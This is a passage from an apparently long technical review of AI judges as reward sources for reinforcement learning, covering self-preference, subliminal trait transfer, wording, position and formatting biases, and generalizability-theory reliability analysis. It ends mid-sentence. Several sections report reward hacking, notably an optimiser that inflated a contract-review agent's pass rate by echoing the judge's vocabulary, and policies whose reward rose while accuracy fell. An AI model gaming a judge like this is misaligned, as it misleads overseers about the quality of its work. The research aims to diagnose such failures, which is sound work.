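| A model fine-tuned on the judge's output wrote the data | 19.3–22.3% |
| A close relative of the judge wrote the data | 8.9% |
| A more distant relative wrote the data | 2.8% |
| The judge only compared pairs of answers for DPO | 5.2% |

The DPO result is the most relevant to training on a judge's scores, because the student never learned to imitate the judge's text. Its much smaller score suggests that a judge passes on less of its style by choosing between answers than by writing them. However, Li and colleagues ran DPO once on a fixed set of comparisons, and a longer run that keeps collecting new verdicts could pass on more.

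Judges' ability to recognise their own students' answers explains little of this effect. When asked to identify those answers, the judges generally did no better than guessing. The answers did carry recognisable traces of the teacher, since a small classifier trained to identify which of the three large models had taught a student was right 82% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to neutralise their style, the leakage score for GPT and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%, and neutralising the format had a similar effect. These results suggest that judges respond to familiar features of the text rather than recognising its source. But the score isn't checked against known correct verdicts, so some of the extra support may reflect qualities that a judge has good reason to value and had taught its student.

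### When a related judge gives better results

Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, found that a shared lineage between a policy and its reward model can help. They trained one policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, using the reinforcement-learning method PPO and 17 different reward models. Some reward models started from Tulu models and others from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. Both lines descend from the base model Llama 3.1 8B, but their later training differed.

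| Reward models built on | Benchmark accuracy | Score when picking the best of 16 answers | Policy's score after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu (nine models) | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (three models) | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The policy started at 54.1, so the Llama-based reward models barely improved it, although they did better on the benchmark and at picking among the starting policy's answers. They may have been weak at judging the answers the policy wrote later in training. Changing the KL penalty did not close the gap. The table leaves out three Tulu-based reward models that performed badly on the benchmark and two trained on preference data unlike the PPO prompts. Those two brought the policy to 57.0 and 58.5, so a mismatch in prompts also reduced the gain.

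Self-preference alone can't explain this result, because the policy's scores on separate benchmark tasks improved along with its reward. A reward model may judge small differences more accurately in text like that written by the model it was built from, but Malik and colleagues did not test that explanation. Only three runs used Llama-based reward models, and none used a prompted judge. Plesner and colleagues used prompted judges and saw the opposite pattern. Training a Qwen policy with a Gemma judge produced a much better policy than training it with a judge identical to the starting policy. Shared lineage between judge and policy therefore doesn't reliably predict whether training will go well or badly.

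### Traits that pass through scores

A related judge may also pass on to the policy preferences that have nothing to do with the task. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) made a judge prefer one animal, either through its instructions or by fine-tuning. The judge was otherwise the same model as the policy, either Llama-3.2-1B or Qwen3-1.7B. The policy wrote lists of invented words or numbers and was rewarded with the probability the judge assigned to each list, so the reward directly measured how familiar the text was to the judge. After 80 steps of GRPO, the researchers compared each policy with one trained by a judge that preferred a different animal.

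The policy's preference moved towards the judge's animal in 17 of 46 valid combinations of model, judge, list type and animals, under a test designed to keep false discoveries to about 5%. The effect disappeared when the researchers removed only the difference between the two judges' rewards. Transfer requires the judge to give higher scores to lists that also increase the policy's preference for the judge's animal when training makes those lists more likely. Judges from the other model family also scored lists differently depending on their animal, but they favoured different lists, and Kim and Choi detected no transfer.

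The effects were small. A typical shift changed the relative probability of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several cases the animal that the policy chose hardly changed. In further experiments, judges that favoured rude, harsh or persuasive answers did affect the policy's answers. Most AI judges write a verdict instead of reporting a probability, and a written verdict may carry less of a hidden preference. *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels* (2026) tested a judge that wrote which of two answers it preferred. The paper found no significant transfer when the bias came only from the judge's instructions, but some when the judge had been fine-tuned to have it.

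### Preferences for particular models' styles

A judge can also favour the style of a model other than itself. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, scored 4,800 answers with five reward models, four of them among the best available. They then measured how predictable each answer was to ten language models. For a model $k$ and an answer $y$, they calculated

$$\Delta s_k(y) = s_k(y) - \operatorname{median}_{i \ne k}\, s_i(y),$$

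where $s_k(y)$ is the log-probability of the answer under model $k$, divided by its length in bytes. Subtracting the median removes the predictability that the answer has for all the models, leaving what is typical of model $k$ in particular.

The average correlation between this measure and the reward was weak, with an absolute value of 0.08 to 0.12. Every reward model had stronger correlations with some language models, between 0.2 and 0.4 in either direction. Squaring these stronger correlations suggests that resemblance to a single language model accounts for 4% to 16% of the variation in how a reward model ranks answers. Some of this preference may be deserved, since text typical of a stronger model may also be better. But a policy can learn even a weak preference if it is consistent across prompts.

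These preferences seem to come partly from a reward model's base model and partly from its training data. Malik and colleagues found that reward models ranked text from their own base model, or its close relatives, slightly higher than other reward models did. Those trained on preference data that included Tulu answers also favoured Tulu text more, but the base model still had an effect after the researchers separated the two influences. Using a different model family for each role therefore helps only in part. *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) used a Qwen policy, a Gemma model to score features of its answers and a Gemini judge for the final evaluation, but acknowledges that the judge's own stylistic preferences remain.

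### Does self-preference grow during training?

Researchers have hardly measured whether judges favour text that resembles their own when they grade a model being trained on their scores. Li et al. and Malik et al. compared trained models, and Kim and Choi tracked a preference they had planted. In Zhou's self-judging experiment, self-preference can't explain all of the rise in false acceptances, because judges from other model families accepted many of the same errors.

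Developers could run a direct test by calculating, at every checkpoint, the lift that Awuni and colleagues defined. Suppose a related judge accepts 60% of the policy's wrong answers at the start and 75% at the end, while unrelated judges accept 58% and then 68%. The lift has grown from 2 to 7 points, which accounts for 5 points of the related judge's 15-point increase, and the unrelated judges share the other 10. But the lift might have grown because the policy learned the quirks of the judge that supplied its reward, which could happen with any judge. A second run, in which an unrelated judge supplies the reward and the related judge grades answers without affecting training, would show whether the lift also grows without that incentive.

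## How much do the judge's instructions and format change the reward?

The same judge can score the same answer differently if the developer rewords the instructions, swaps the order of two answers, changes the scale or adds a reference answer. Its verdict can also change when an identical request is repeated. These effects matter most in training when they consistently favour one kind of answer, because random variation and uniform shifts largely cancel out.

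### Wording

In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) gave 25 judges 880 items with human labels. Each judge received two instructions that asked for the same decision in different words, and received each instruction twice. To isolate the effect of rewording, the researchers measured how much lower a judge's agreement with itself was across the two wordings than on a repeated wording.

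| Task | Average loss of agreement |
|---|---|
| Rate a summary's coherence from 1 to 5 | 18.1 points |
| Decide whether a statement is true | 5.7 points |
| Pick the better of two answers | 4.5 points |
| Pick the more relevant of two passages | 3.4 points |

These averages leave out judges that agreed with themselves less than 90% of the time on a task. Only the first two losses clearly exceeded the researchers' two-point threshold after allowing for the similarity of judges from the same company. The researchers did not have people confirm that each pair of instructions asked for exactly the same judgment.

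Rerunning a judge with the same instructions would reveal little of this effect. In *JudgeSense*, Llama 3 8B gave the same coherence rating every time it received the same instruction twice, but changed a third of its ratings when the wording changed. A training run normally keeps one wording throughout, so the wording affects the scores in the same way each time. If it favours a particular kind of answer, the policy can learn to give that kind of answer. *JudgeSense* did not examine whether the wordings it tested favour particular kinds of answer.

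Wording can also change a judge's severity, meaning how low it scores on average compared with other judges. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) ranked 11 judges of student essays by severity, then ranked them again with a reworded rubric. The Kendall correlation between the two rankings was 0.89 for Portuguese essays, which means about 3 of the 55 pairs of judges swapped places, and 0.56 for English essays, which means about 12 did. A change in severity alone does little harm under GRPO if the same judge scores the whole group with the same wording.

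Item response theory, a method from educational testing, can separate severity from other effects of wording. Testing specialists use it to estimate a student's ability and the properties of each exam question together. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, treated the answers as the students and the versions of the judge's prompt as the questions. In their model, the probability that answer $j$ scores at least $k$ under version $p$ is

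$$P(Y_{pj} \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha_p(\theta_j - \beta_{pk})}}.$$

Here $\theta_j$ is the quality of the answer, $\beta_{pk}$ is the quality needed for an even chance of scoring $k$ or more, and $\alpha_p$ is how sharply scores respond to quality. A version that raises every $\beta_{pk}$ makes the judge stricter, and one that lowers $\alpha_p$ weakens the link between quality and reward. The model assumes that all versions measure the same single quality, so it would not identify, for example, a wording that rewards confident answers.

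Choi and colleagues tested seven judges by adding typing errors, extra line breaks and synonyms to the prompt. For each version of the prompt, they calculated how much quality varied among answers with the same score. They then divided the standard deviation of this figure across versions by its mean, and treated ratios below 0.10 as acceptable. No judge met that standard on every criterion. More detailed instructions usually helped. For GPT-4o's ratings of how natural a conversation sounded, the ratio fell from 0.28 to 0.10 with detailed instructions, and to 0.01 when the judge also reasoned step by step. But for GPT-4o-mini, adding the reasoning step raised the ratio from 0.21 to 0.47.

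Stricter instructions can make a judge pick a winner less often. In *LLM Judges Have Dark Current*, Usami, Hara and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-32B compare a better and a worse answer in 204 trials. Under neutral instructions, it chose the better answer 168 times and the worse one 35 times. Under strict instructions, those counts fell to 120 and 16, and ties rose from 1 to 67. If a win earns +1, a loss −1 and a tie 0, the better answer's average reward falls from 0.65 to 0.51. When the judge did pick a winner, it was right slightly more often under strict instructions (88%, up from 83%). Two newer judges changed much less between the two sets of instructions.

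### Instructions tuned to a small sample

Developers often revise a judge's prompt until it agrees with a set of human scores. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a prompt for grading code quality that reached 80% exact agreement on the 15 code directories used to tune it, but 51.9% on the full set of 54. If the full set included the original 15 with the same verdicts, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Some of this drop may come from the labels because senior engineers scored only the first 15 directories, and a model calibrated to their scores labelled the rest.

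Four further rounds of changes to the rubric, which added tighter definitions, score limits and checking steps, left agreement at 43% to 46%, no better than with the original prompt. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before its score, with the rubric unchanged, then raised agreement from 42.6% to 51.9%. That gain amounts to five directories in a single run, so its size is uncertain.

During training, a judge with an overfitted prompt repeats its errors as consistently as a judge with any other fixed prompt, so the policy may learn to exploit them.

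### The order of two answers

In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) had four judges compare 12 systems with a fixed baseline and showed them each pair of answers in both orders. On average, a system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first. Judges in *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, also favoured the first answer on average, and kept their verdict in only 64.8% of comparisons when the answers were swapped.

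Some judges strongly favour the second answer instead. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the order of the two summaries affected Claude Haiku 4.5's verdict on 908 pairs. When shown those pairs in both orders, it chose whichever summary came second for 794 of them and whichever came first for only one.

A policy cannot choose where its answer appears, so the judge's preference for the answer shown first acts as noise if the training software randomises the order. Suppose the software compares four equally good answers in pairs and always shows the earlier-written answer first. With an effect of 8.6 points, the earliest answer would win 8.6 points more often than the latest. This advantage is unrelated to content, so the policy learns nothing useful from it, but it adds noise to every group of answers. Judging each pair in both orders removes the average effect but requires twice as many judgements.

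A fixed order is riskier when the judge compares each of the policy's answers with a baseline and always sees the policy's answer first. The advantage of coming first would cancel within the group if it were constant, but in Anand's experiment it varied between systems, with a standard deviation of 7.3 points and a maximum of 25. If some kinds of answers benefit more from coming first, the policy could learn to write them.

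### Two identical answers

A simple way to test whether position affects a judge's verdict is to show it two copies of the same answer, where the only correct verdict is a tie. Usami and colleagues did this with 102 answers, two judges and two versions of the instructions, and neither judge ever preferred one copy. They then repeated the test with two other judges. One of these, gpt-oss-120b, preferred one copy in 2 of 102 trials under neutral instructions. The other three combinations of judge and instructions produced no false preferences.

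*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) also used identical answers and found almost no position bias in five judges. Passing this test does not rule out position bias, although the paper concludes that it is now negligible. In another experiment by Usami and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B declared a tie on all 40 pairs of identical texts, but when it compared 60 pairs of differently worded answers that met the same requirements, it chose the same position in both orders for 58 of them. The second test is closer to training, where answers in a group are often similar in quality but seldom identical. Other judges may do better, since three that compared differently written but equivalent programs declared a tie on all 96 pairs.

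Soumik found a much larger bias towards formatting. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings, lists or similar markup to the same content in plain prose. On a sample of these pairs, two people chose the formatted version 57% of the time on average, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The policy controls an answer's formatting but not its position, so it can learn to exploit this bias.

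### The scoring scale

A rubric that describes every possible score turns grading into a multiple-choice question, and the order of the choices can affect the result. Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026), in *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, tested six judges with ten orderings that put each score in each position equally often. A judge with no position preference would choose each of five positions 20% of the time. When grading summaries, Gemma-3-27B chose the last position 31.4% of the time and the first 11.5%, while GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first.

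This preference appeared on scales with two, three, five and nine points. For five of the six judges, it was weakest on the three-point or five-point scale. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion to a different position also changed its average score by up to 0.8 points on a five-point scale.

If a fixed order raises or lowers all scores similarly, the shift largely cancels within a GRPO group, but Xu and colleagues found that order affected some answers more than others. They ranked four answers to each prompt using ten repeats of one fixed order, then again using ten different orders. The top answer differed between the two rankings on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. A policy could learn from these changes only if they consistently favoured some kind of answer, which the study did not test.

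The number of points on the scale also affects how finely the judge can distinguish between answers. Rounding to whole points gives answers that deserve 3.4 and 3.6 scores of 3 and 4, but gives answers that deserve 3.6 and 4.4 the same score of 4, so training favours neither. These errors don't favour any particular kind of answer, so over many prompts they act mostly as noise. In experiments by Choi and colleagues, replacing a three-point scale with a five-point one made estimates of quality more precise, but seven points brought no consistent further gain.

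Anand tested a larger change of format on MT-Bench, a set of conversation prompts. Replacing a general 0–5 rubric with MT-Bench's own template, 1–10 scale and reference answers raised the share of score variance due to differences between systems from 4.8% to 8.4%. Anand made all three changes at once, so the result does not show how much the scale contributed.

### Reference answers

A reference answer can help a judge find errors, but it may also bias the judge towards answers that resemble it. Usami and colleagues tested this on 32 programming tasks by showing the judge a reference program that it could not select. With the reference, Qwen3.8 chose a correct program over a faulty one in 98% of comparisons, up from 92%. But it correctly declared a tie between two equivalent programs only 86% of the time, down from 100%, possibly because it favoured the program that looked more like the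 reference. A second judge, gpt-oss-120b, showed no change.

A system can learn to exploit this kind of comparison. In one of Wahi's projects, a judge compared an agent's explanations of faults in contracts with explanations by human reviewers. An automatic optimiser rewrote the agent's prompt so that every explanation used vocabulary the judge favoured. The pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, although the agent was no better at finding faults. The optimiser did not change the model's weights, but reinforcement learning could reward the same behaviour.

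Giving a judge the reference answer does not remove its other weaknesses. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports a training run that collapsed because the judge accepted very short answers with no real reasoning, even though it had the correct solution. The same weakness appeared with other prompt formats and with judges from other model families.

### Repeated sampling

Variation between identical requests is noise. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models compared the same answers 50 times on each of 29 tasks. On average, 13.6% of verdicts differed from the majority verdict for that task. The study randomised the order of the answers between trials, so some of this variation may come from order rather than noise.

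Yagubyan found that it took a majority vote of 11 to match the judge's usual verdict 95% of the time on average. Three votes would have achieved about the same if every task had a disagreement rate of 13.6%, but disagreement was concentrated in a few close comparisons. Each judge gave the same verdict all 50 times on at least a quarter of the tasks. On one task, disagreement reached 56%, which is possible because ties counted as a third verdict.

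Taking a majority vote can strengthen a judge's small bias. If a judge chooses confident answers over equally good hesitant ones 55% of the time, a majority of 11 independent votes would choose the confident answer about 63% of the time, and with enough votes it would nearly always do so. Using the share of votes as the reward reduces noise but keeps the average preference at 55%. Setting the judge's temperature to zero, so that it always picks the most likely next word, can turn a slight preference into a fixed verdict, much as a majority vote can.

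Repeated voting also doesn't remove the effect of the prompt's wording. When Yagubyan used a second, equivalent prompt, the majority verdict changed in 25% of cases.

### Would varying the wording during training help?

Drawing the wording at random could turn some of its bias into noise. For wording $w$, the sum used by Wang and colleagues becomes

$$J_w = r_{\text{true}} + B + D_w + \epsilon,$$

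where $B$ is the average bias across the wordings and $D_w$ is the difference for one of them. Over many draws, $D_w$ averages to zero, but $B$ remains.

Suppose a judge accepts a certain kind of wrong answer 90% of the time under one wording of its instructions and 10% of the time under each of three others. Choosing among the four wordings at random lowers the average acceptance rate to 30%. Training then discourages that kind of answer on prompts where the judge accepts more than 30% of all answers. On a hard prompt where the judge accepts only 20%, training still reinforces it, though less strongly than with the first wording alone.

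The judge should grade all the answers in a group with the same wording of its instructions, or the same set of wordings. Otherwise one answer could outscore another just because the judge graded it under more lenient instructions.

The evidence for this approach is indirect. Xu and colleagues found that averaging over different orders of the score options brought some judges closer to human ratings, but they did not train a policy on these scores. For the judges that improved, three orders gave about two-thirds of the gain from ten, and five gave about 85%. Repeating one fixed order ten times gave only 8% of that gain. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) randomises the order of answers when collecting rewards for training, after finding that changing the order moved one reward model's accuracy on an instruction-following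 test by 46 points.

Rewording a judge's instructions may not remove its biases from the reward. Liu and colleagues rewrote the instructions of the judge they tested, but it still gave high scores to adversarial answers. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) combined the verdicts of several models while training a policy on school mathematics. The reward was smoother than with a single judge, but in both cases it kept rising late in training while the policy's accuracy fell. Different models probably have more varied weaknesses than one model with several wordings, so rewording alone is unlikely to have prevented the decline.

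## How much of a judge's score comes from the judge?

When one judge gives an answer 7 and another gives it 4, one judge may be stricter with every answer, the two may disagree about this answer in particular, or either might have given a different score on another run. General strictness cancels out of a GRPO update, and chance mostly averages out over many prompts. A lasting disagreement about certain kinds of answers doesn't cancel or average out, so it can change what the policy learns. Generalizability theory estimates the size of each effect from a table of scores.

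Lee Cronbach and three colleagues gave the first full account of generalizability theory in *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements* (1972). Brennan (2003) explains in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory* that older test theory put all the error in a score into a single term, whereas generalizability theory splits it by source. Cronbach and his colleagues designed the theory for tests of people, but the arithmetic is the same for AI judges.

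### Splitting scores into components

The *object of measurement* is what the scores are meant to tell apart, which in an exam is usually the student. A *facet* is a condition that could have been different, such as the question or the rater. In a *crossed* design, every rater scores every student on every question, which lets researchers separate the effects of the facets. Researchers first run a generalizability study to estimate the *variance components*, which are the parts of the spread in scores that come from the objects, from each facet and from their interactions. They then use those estimates in a decision study to predict how reliable the scores would be with a different number of questions or raters, without collecting new scores.

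In this invented example, the objects are three answers to the same prompt, and the only facet is the judge.

| Answer | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 6 | 7.5 |
| B | 7 | 4 | 5.5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mean | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The answers' means differ from the overall mean by 2.5, 0.5 and −3, and the judges' means differ from it by 1 and −1. Removing both effects from judge 1's scores leaves 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and for judge 2 the signs are reversed. Analysis of variance turns these differences into mean squares:

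$$MS_{\text{answer}} = \frac{2\,(2.5^2+0.5^2+3^2)}{2} = 15.5, \qquad MS_{\text{judge}} = \frac{3\,(1^2+1^2)}{1} = 6,$$

$$MS_{\text{rest}} = \frac{2\,(0.5^2+0.5^2+1^2)}{2} = 1.5.$$

The leftover disagreement also inflates the mean squares for answers and judges, so the next step subtracts it, then divides by the number of scores behind each mean:

$$\sigma^2_{\text{answer}} = \frac{15.5-1.5}{2} = 7, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{judge}} = \frac{6-1.5}{3} = 1.5, \qquad \sigma^2_{\text{rest}} = 1.5.$$

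The judge component reflects differences in severity, since judge 2's scores are two points lower on average. The remaining 1.5 combines disagreement about particular answers with chance. Separating them would require each judge to score each answer more than once. A real study would also need many more answers and judges, because estimates from a table this small are very imprecise.

### Ranking answers and passing them

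How much these components matter depends on how the developer uses the scores. A *relative* decision only asks which answers are better, so a judge's severity does no harm. An *absolute* decision compares each score with a fixed mark, and severity then counts as error. Each kind of decision has its own coefficient:

$$E\rho^2 = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{object}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{object}}+\sigma^2_{\delta}}, \qquad \Phi = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{object}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{object}}+\sigma^2_{\Delta}}.$$

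$E\rho^2$ is the generalizability coefficient, and $\sigma^2_\delta$ is the relative error variance. $\Phi$ is the index of dependability, and $\sigma^2_\Delta$ is the absolute error variance. With one judge in the invented example, $E\rho^2$ is 7/(7 + 1.5), or 0.82, and $\Phi$ is 7/(7 + 3), or 0.70.

GRPO makes relative decisions, while a developer who keeps only answers scoring above 7 for later training makes absolute ones.

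The same judges can look very different under the two kinds of decision. Sunkavalli had 12 judges score 977 Portuguese essays. Each judge's scores correlated with the human scores at between 0.47 and 0.56, so the judges seemed about equally good at ranking essays. But their average scores differed by up to 219 points on a 1,000-point scale. The judge component made up 16.7% of the total variance, second only to the differences between essays. With a fixed pass mark, the choice of judge would have decided the result for many students.

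### More questions or more raters

Brennan (1992), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Generalizability Theory*, works through a writing test in which several raters score each student's answers to several questions. The example has these variance components, each for a single score:

| Source of variation | Component |
|---|---|
| Students | 0.25 |
| Questions | 0.06 |
| Raters | 0.02 |
| Student by question | 0.15 |
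| Student by rater | 0.04 |
| Question by rater | 0.00 |
| All three together, plus chance | 0.12 |

The student-by-question component is large because some students do better on one question and others on another. The student-by-rater component is the extent to which raters rank the students differently. If each student's final score is an average over $n_q$ questions and $n_r$ raters, the relative error variance is

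$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{0.15}{n_q} + \frac{0.04}{n_r} + \frac{0.12}{n_q\,n_r}.$$

With three questions and two raters, the relative error variance is 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.09, so the generalizability coefficient is 0.25/0.34, or 0.74. For absolute decisions, differences in question difficulty and rater severity add 0.06/3 + 0.02/2 = 0.03 to the error, so the index of dependability is 0.25/0.37, or 0.68.

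| Questions | Raters | Relative error variance | Generalizability coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 0.090 | 0.74 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.070 | 0.78 |
| 6 | 2 | 0.055 | 0.82 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 0.040 | 0.86 |

Doubling the questions and doubling the raters both give 12 scores per student, but extra questions help more because students' results vary more between questions than between raters. The older Spearman–Brown formula predicts 0.85 in both cases because it assumes that doubling the number of scores halves all of the error. The table also shows that the coefficient can't exceed 0.86 with a single rater, however many questions the students answer, because extra questions don't reduce the 0.04 that comes from the rater's own ranking of the students.

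### The ceiling for a single judge

Anand applied the same method to benchmarks that AI judges score, with the AI systems under test in place of the students. Nine judges scored answers from 42 systems (14 models with three prompt configurations each) on a scale of 0 to 5, producing about 350,000 judgments. The questions, or items, came from MT-Bench, Arena-Hard, AlpacaEval 2 and a set that Anand had selected for its ability to separate systems.

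Each judge scored each answer three times, which makes it possible to tell random variation in a judge's scores from disagreement between judges. At first, 99.8% of the repeats were exact copies because the software that relayed the requests had stored the earlier replies and returned them again. If Anand had not noticed, the judges would have seemed almost perfectly consistent.

For $n_i$ items, $n_j$ judges and $n_r$ runs, the relative error variance is

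$$\sigma^2_\delta = \frac{\sigma^2_{si}}{n_i} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sj}}{n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_{sij}}{n_i n_j} + \frac{\sigma^2_e}{n_i n_j n_r},$$

where $s$ stands for system, $i$ for item, $j$ for judge and $e$ for chance. Adding items shrinks every term except $\sigma^2_{sj}/n_j$. With one judge and an unlimited number of items, only that term remains, so the coefficient approaches

$$\frac{\sigma^2_s}{\sigma^2_s+\sigma^2_{sj}}.$$

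The system-by-judge component, $\sigma^2_{sj}$, captures a judge's tendency to favour a system more than other judges do, across all items. For example, a judge that scores long answers higher will favour a system that writes them, whatever the question. This disagreement matters most in training because it doesn't average out over many prompts.

On MT-Bench, differences between systems accounted for only about 4.5% of the total variance (a component of 0.044). With 30 items and one run, a single judge had a coefficient of 0.463, and adding items could not raise it above 0.600. That ceiling implies a system-by-judge component of about 0.029.

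The ceilings depend heavily on which judges the calculation includes. Anand's nine judges included a deliberately weak model, an old one, and a second copy of one model, served by a different provider. The other six are current models from two families. Anand treats the result from these six as the main one because they resemble a panel a developer would choose.

| Items | Ceiling, nine judges | Ceiling, six current judges | Judges needed for 0.8 (nine-judge data) | Judges needed for 0.8 (six-judge data) |
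|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 | 25 | 5 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 | 7 | 3 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 | 2 | 1 |
| Anand's selected items | 0.746 | 0.929 | 2 | 1 |

The last two columns assume 30 items and three runs. A reliability of 0.8 is conventionally considered acceptable. With the six current judges, a single judge could reach 0.8 on every set except MT-Bench, given enough items. These estimates are uncertain. For example, the 95% interval for MT-Bench with six judges runs from 0.68 to 0.87.

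The figure of 25 judges is high partly because there are only 30 items. A coefficient of 0.8 on MT-Bench allows a relative error variance of 0.011. With 30 items, about 0.0095 of that comes from differences in how systems compare from one item to the next, which adding judges doesn't reduce. By the same formula, about four judges would be enough with 100 items. A developer who already has several judges may therefore gain more from adding items than from adding another judge.

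When Anand averaged judges in groups of two or three, the system-by-judge component fell about as much as theory predicts, to between 0.93 and 1.11 times the predicted value. But adding a second copy of the same model contributed almost nothing, because the two copies disagreed only 1.4% to 5.0% as much as different current models did.

### Pairwise comparisons have a higher ceiling

The ceiling for a single judge was close to 1 in Anand's pairwise experiment, described earlier. With both orders of presentation included, the system component was 0.0801 and the system-by-judge component only 0.0011, which gives a ceiling of 0.986, with a 95% interval from 0.934 to 1.000. The complete data covered 11 systems, some of them from 2023 and easy to tell apart from newer ones. Without the older models, the ceiling was still 0.954 to 0.974.

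On matched data, the switch to MT-Bench's own scoring format, also described earlier, raised the ceiling for single-answer scores from 0.623 to 0.798.

Anand suggests that judges agree more easily on which answer is better than on the exact score an answer deserves. Pairwise verdicts aren't necessarily more accurate, though. He and colleagues found in the experiments described earlier that judges agreed with people more often when scoring answers one at a time rather than in pairs. The two findings are compatible, because judges can agree closely with one another and still differ from people. Anand's result also concerns averages over many items, whereas a GRPO update depends on verdicts about individual answers.

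### What the scores are measuring

A judge that accounts for 40% of the variance in scores can be a serious problem or irrelevant, depending on what the study measures. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated where the uncertainty in the average safety score came from on AILuminate, a benchmark in which judges decide whether a model's response is safe. Three judges assessed 141 responses from four models, using five wordings of the instructions and eight repeated runs.

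| Source | Share of the variance of the average score |
|---|---|
| Choice of judge | 43.8% |
| Differences between items | 20.8% |
| Item-by-judge disagreement | 16.7% |
| Wording-by-judge disagreement | 12.4% |

The three sources that involve the judge add up to about 73%. The total stayed between 68% and 83% when Messing left out each judge in turn, so it doesn't depend on any single judge. Using three judges and three wordings, with no repeated runs, would roughly halve the standard error compared with one judge and one wording, but would take nine times as many judge calls. Using all three judges with five wordings and eight repeats would take 120 times as many calls and reduce the standard error by only about another 5%.

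The choice of judge has such a large share because these shares describe an average score, which a strict judge lowers directly. In a GRPO group, that strictness would cancel, but disagreement about individual responses would remain. The published share greatly understates this item-by-judge disagreement because Messing's formula divides it by the number of both items and judges, while dividing differences in strictness only by the number of judges. Undoing the division by 141 items suggests that, for a single response, item-by-judge disagreement has roughly 50 times the variance of differences in strictness. A developer who read only the published shares might therefore recalibrate a strict judge when the training problem is disagreement over individual answers.

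*Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (Song, Lee and Jiao, 2025) treats students as the objects of measurement. Two human raters and seven AI models scored four pieces of writing in Chinese by each of 30 students. The human raters were more reliable overall, although the AI models did reasonably well on stories. Because the aim is to measure the student, variation between a student's own pieces counts as error. If the aim were to grade each piece, the raters should detect that variation.

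The results also depend on how much the graded systems differ in quality. Most of Anand's systems differed more than the closely matched models that developers usually compare. When Anand kept only ten current frontier models, the share of variance due to systems on MT-Bench fell from 4.5% to 2.8%. Counting each model once, instead of counting its three prompt configurations separately, lowered the nine-judge ceiling from 0.600 to 0.404. The judges were the same in both comparisons, so these drops don't mean that the judges got worse.

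When a developer uses GRPO, the object of measurement is a single answer from a group that the same policy wrote for the same prompt. These answers often differ less than answers from different models, so the same amount of disagreement between judges would give a lower coefficient. None of these studies measured reliability within such groups or treated the training checkpoint as a facet.

### Why one judge cannot reveal its own variance

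A developer with only one judge can still calculate reliability statistics, but they may say little about that judge. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrated this with the Kuder–Richardson coefficient, KR-20, which measures how consistently the lines of a checklist rank a set of answers:

$$\text{KR-20} = \frac{K}{K-1}\left(1-\frac{\sum_k p_k(1-p_k)}{s^2}\right).$$

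$K$ is the number of lines in the checklist, $p_k$ is the share of answers that satisfy line $k$, and $s^2$ is the variance of the answers' total scores. The formula has no term for differences between judges.

Zhu built 210 short answers to science questions by including some of ten required claims and leaving out others, so the correct verdicts were known in advance. Claude Haiku 4.5 checked each answer against the ten claims. It produced usable verdicts for 180 answers, and 4.72% of the individual verdicts were wrong. KR-20 was 0.5223 for the judge's verdicts and 0.5231 for the correct ones. A developer who used KR-20 to measure the judge's reliability would therefore have given a perfect judge almost the same score.

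The close match was partly a coincidence. Random errors at the same rates would have lowered the coefficient to about 0.470, but the judge's mistakes were concentrated in certain answers and questions, which raised it again. In simulations with the error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from about 0.01 when the answers were equally good to 0.68 when their quality varied widely. A judge with a 10% error rate had a coefficient of 0.451, and one with a 20% error rate had 0.457 because the answers it judged were more varied.

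In generalizability theory, Brennan calls a condition that never changes a *fixed* facet, and its interaction with the object being measured counts as a real difference between objects. In the writing test, with three questions and two raters, fixing the raters moves 0.04/2 = 0.02 from the error variance to the variance between students. The coefficient rises from 0.74 to 0.79 with the same scores, because it no longer reflects whether other raters would agree. With one judge and one set of instructions, the judge's tastes count as quality in the same way. Training also rewards them as quality, since the judge's score is the policy's only guide.

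Repeated runs don't solve this problem. In a small pilot by Zhu, the judge gave each answer the same score on both runs, which would give a reliability of 1.000 even if the scores were wrong. Zhu proposes having the judge score the same answers with several wordings of its instructions, which can reveal variation even in a judge that always repeats its verdict for a given wording. But three wordings are too few for a precise estimate. In 200 simulated studies of such a judge, the index of dependability averaged 0.865, with the middle 90% of results between 0.667 and 0.988.

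### Errors that all the judges share

Even a crossed study with many judges can only detect errors on which they disagree. Suppose each judge's score for answer $a$ is

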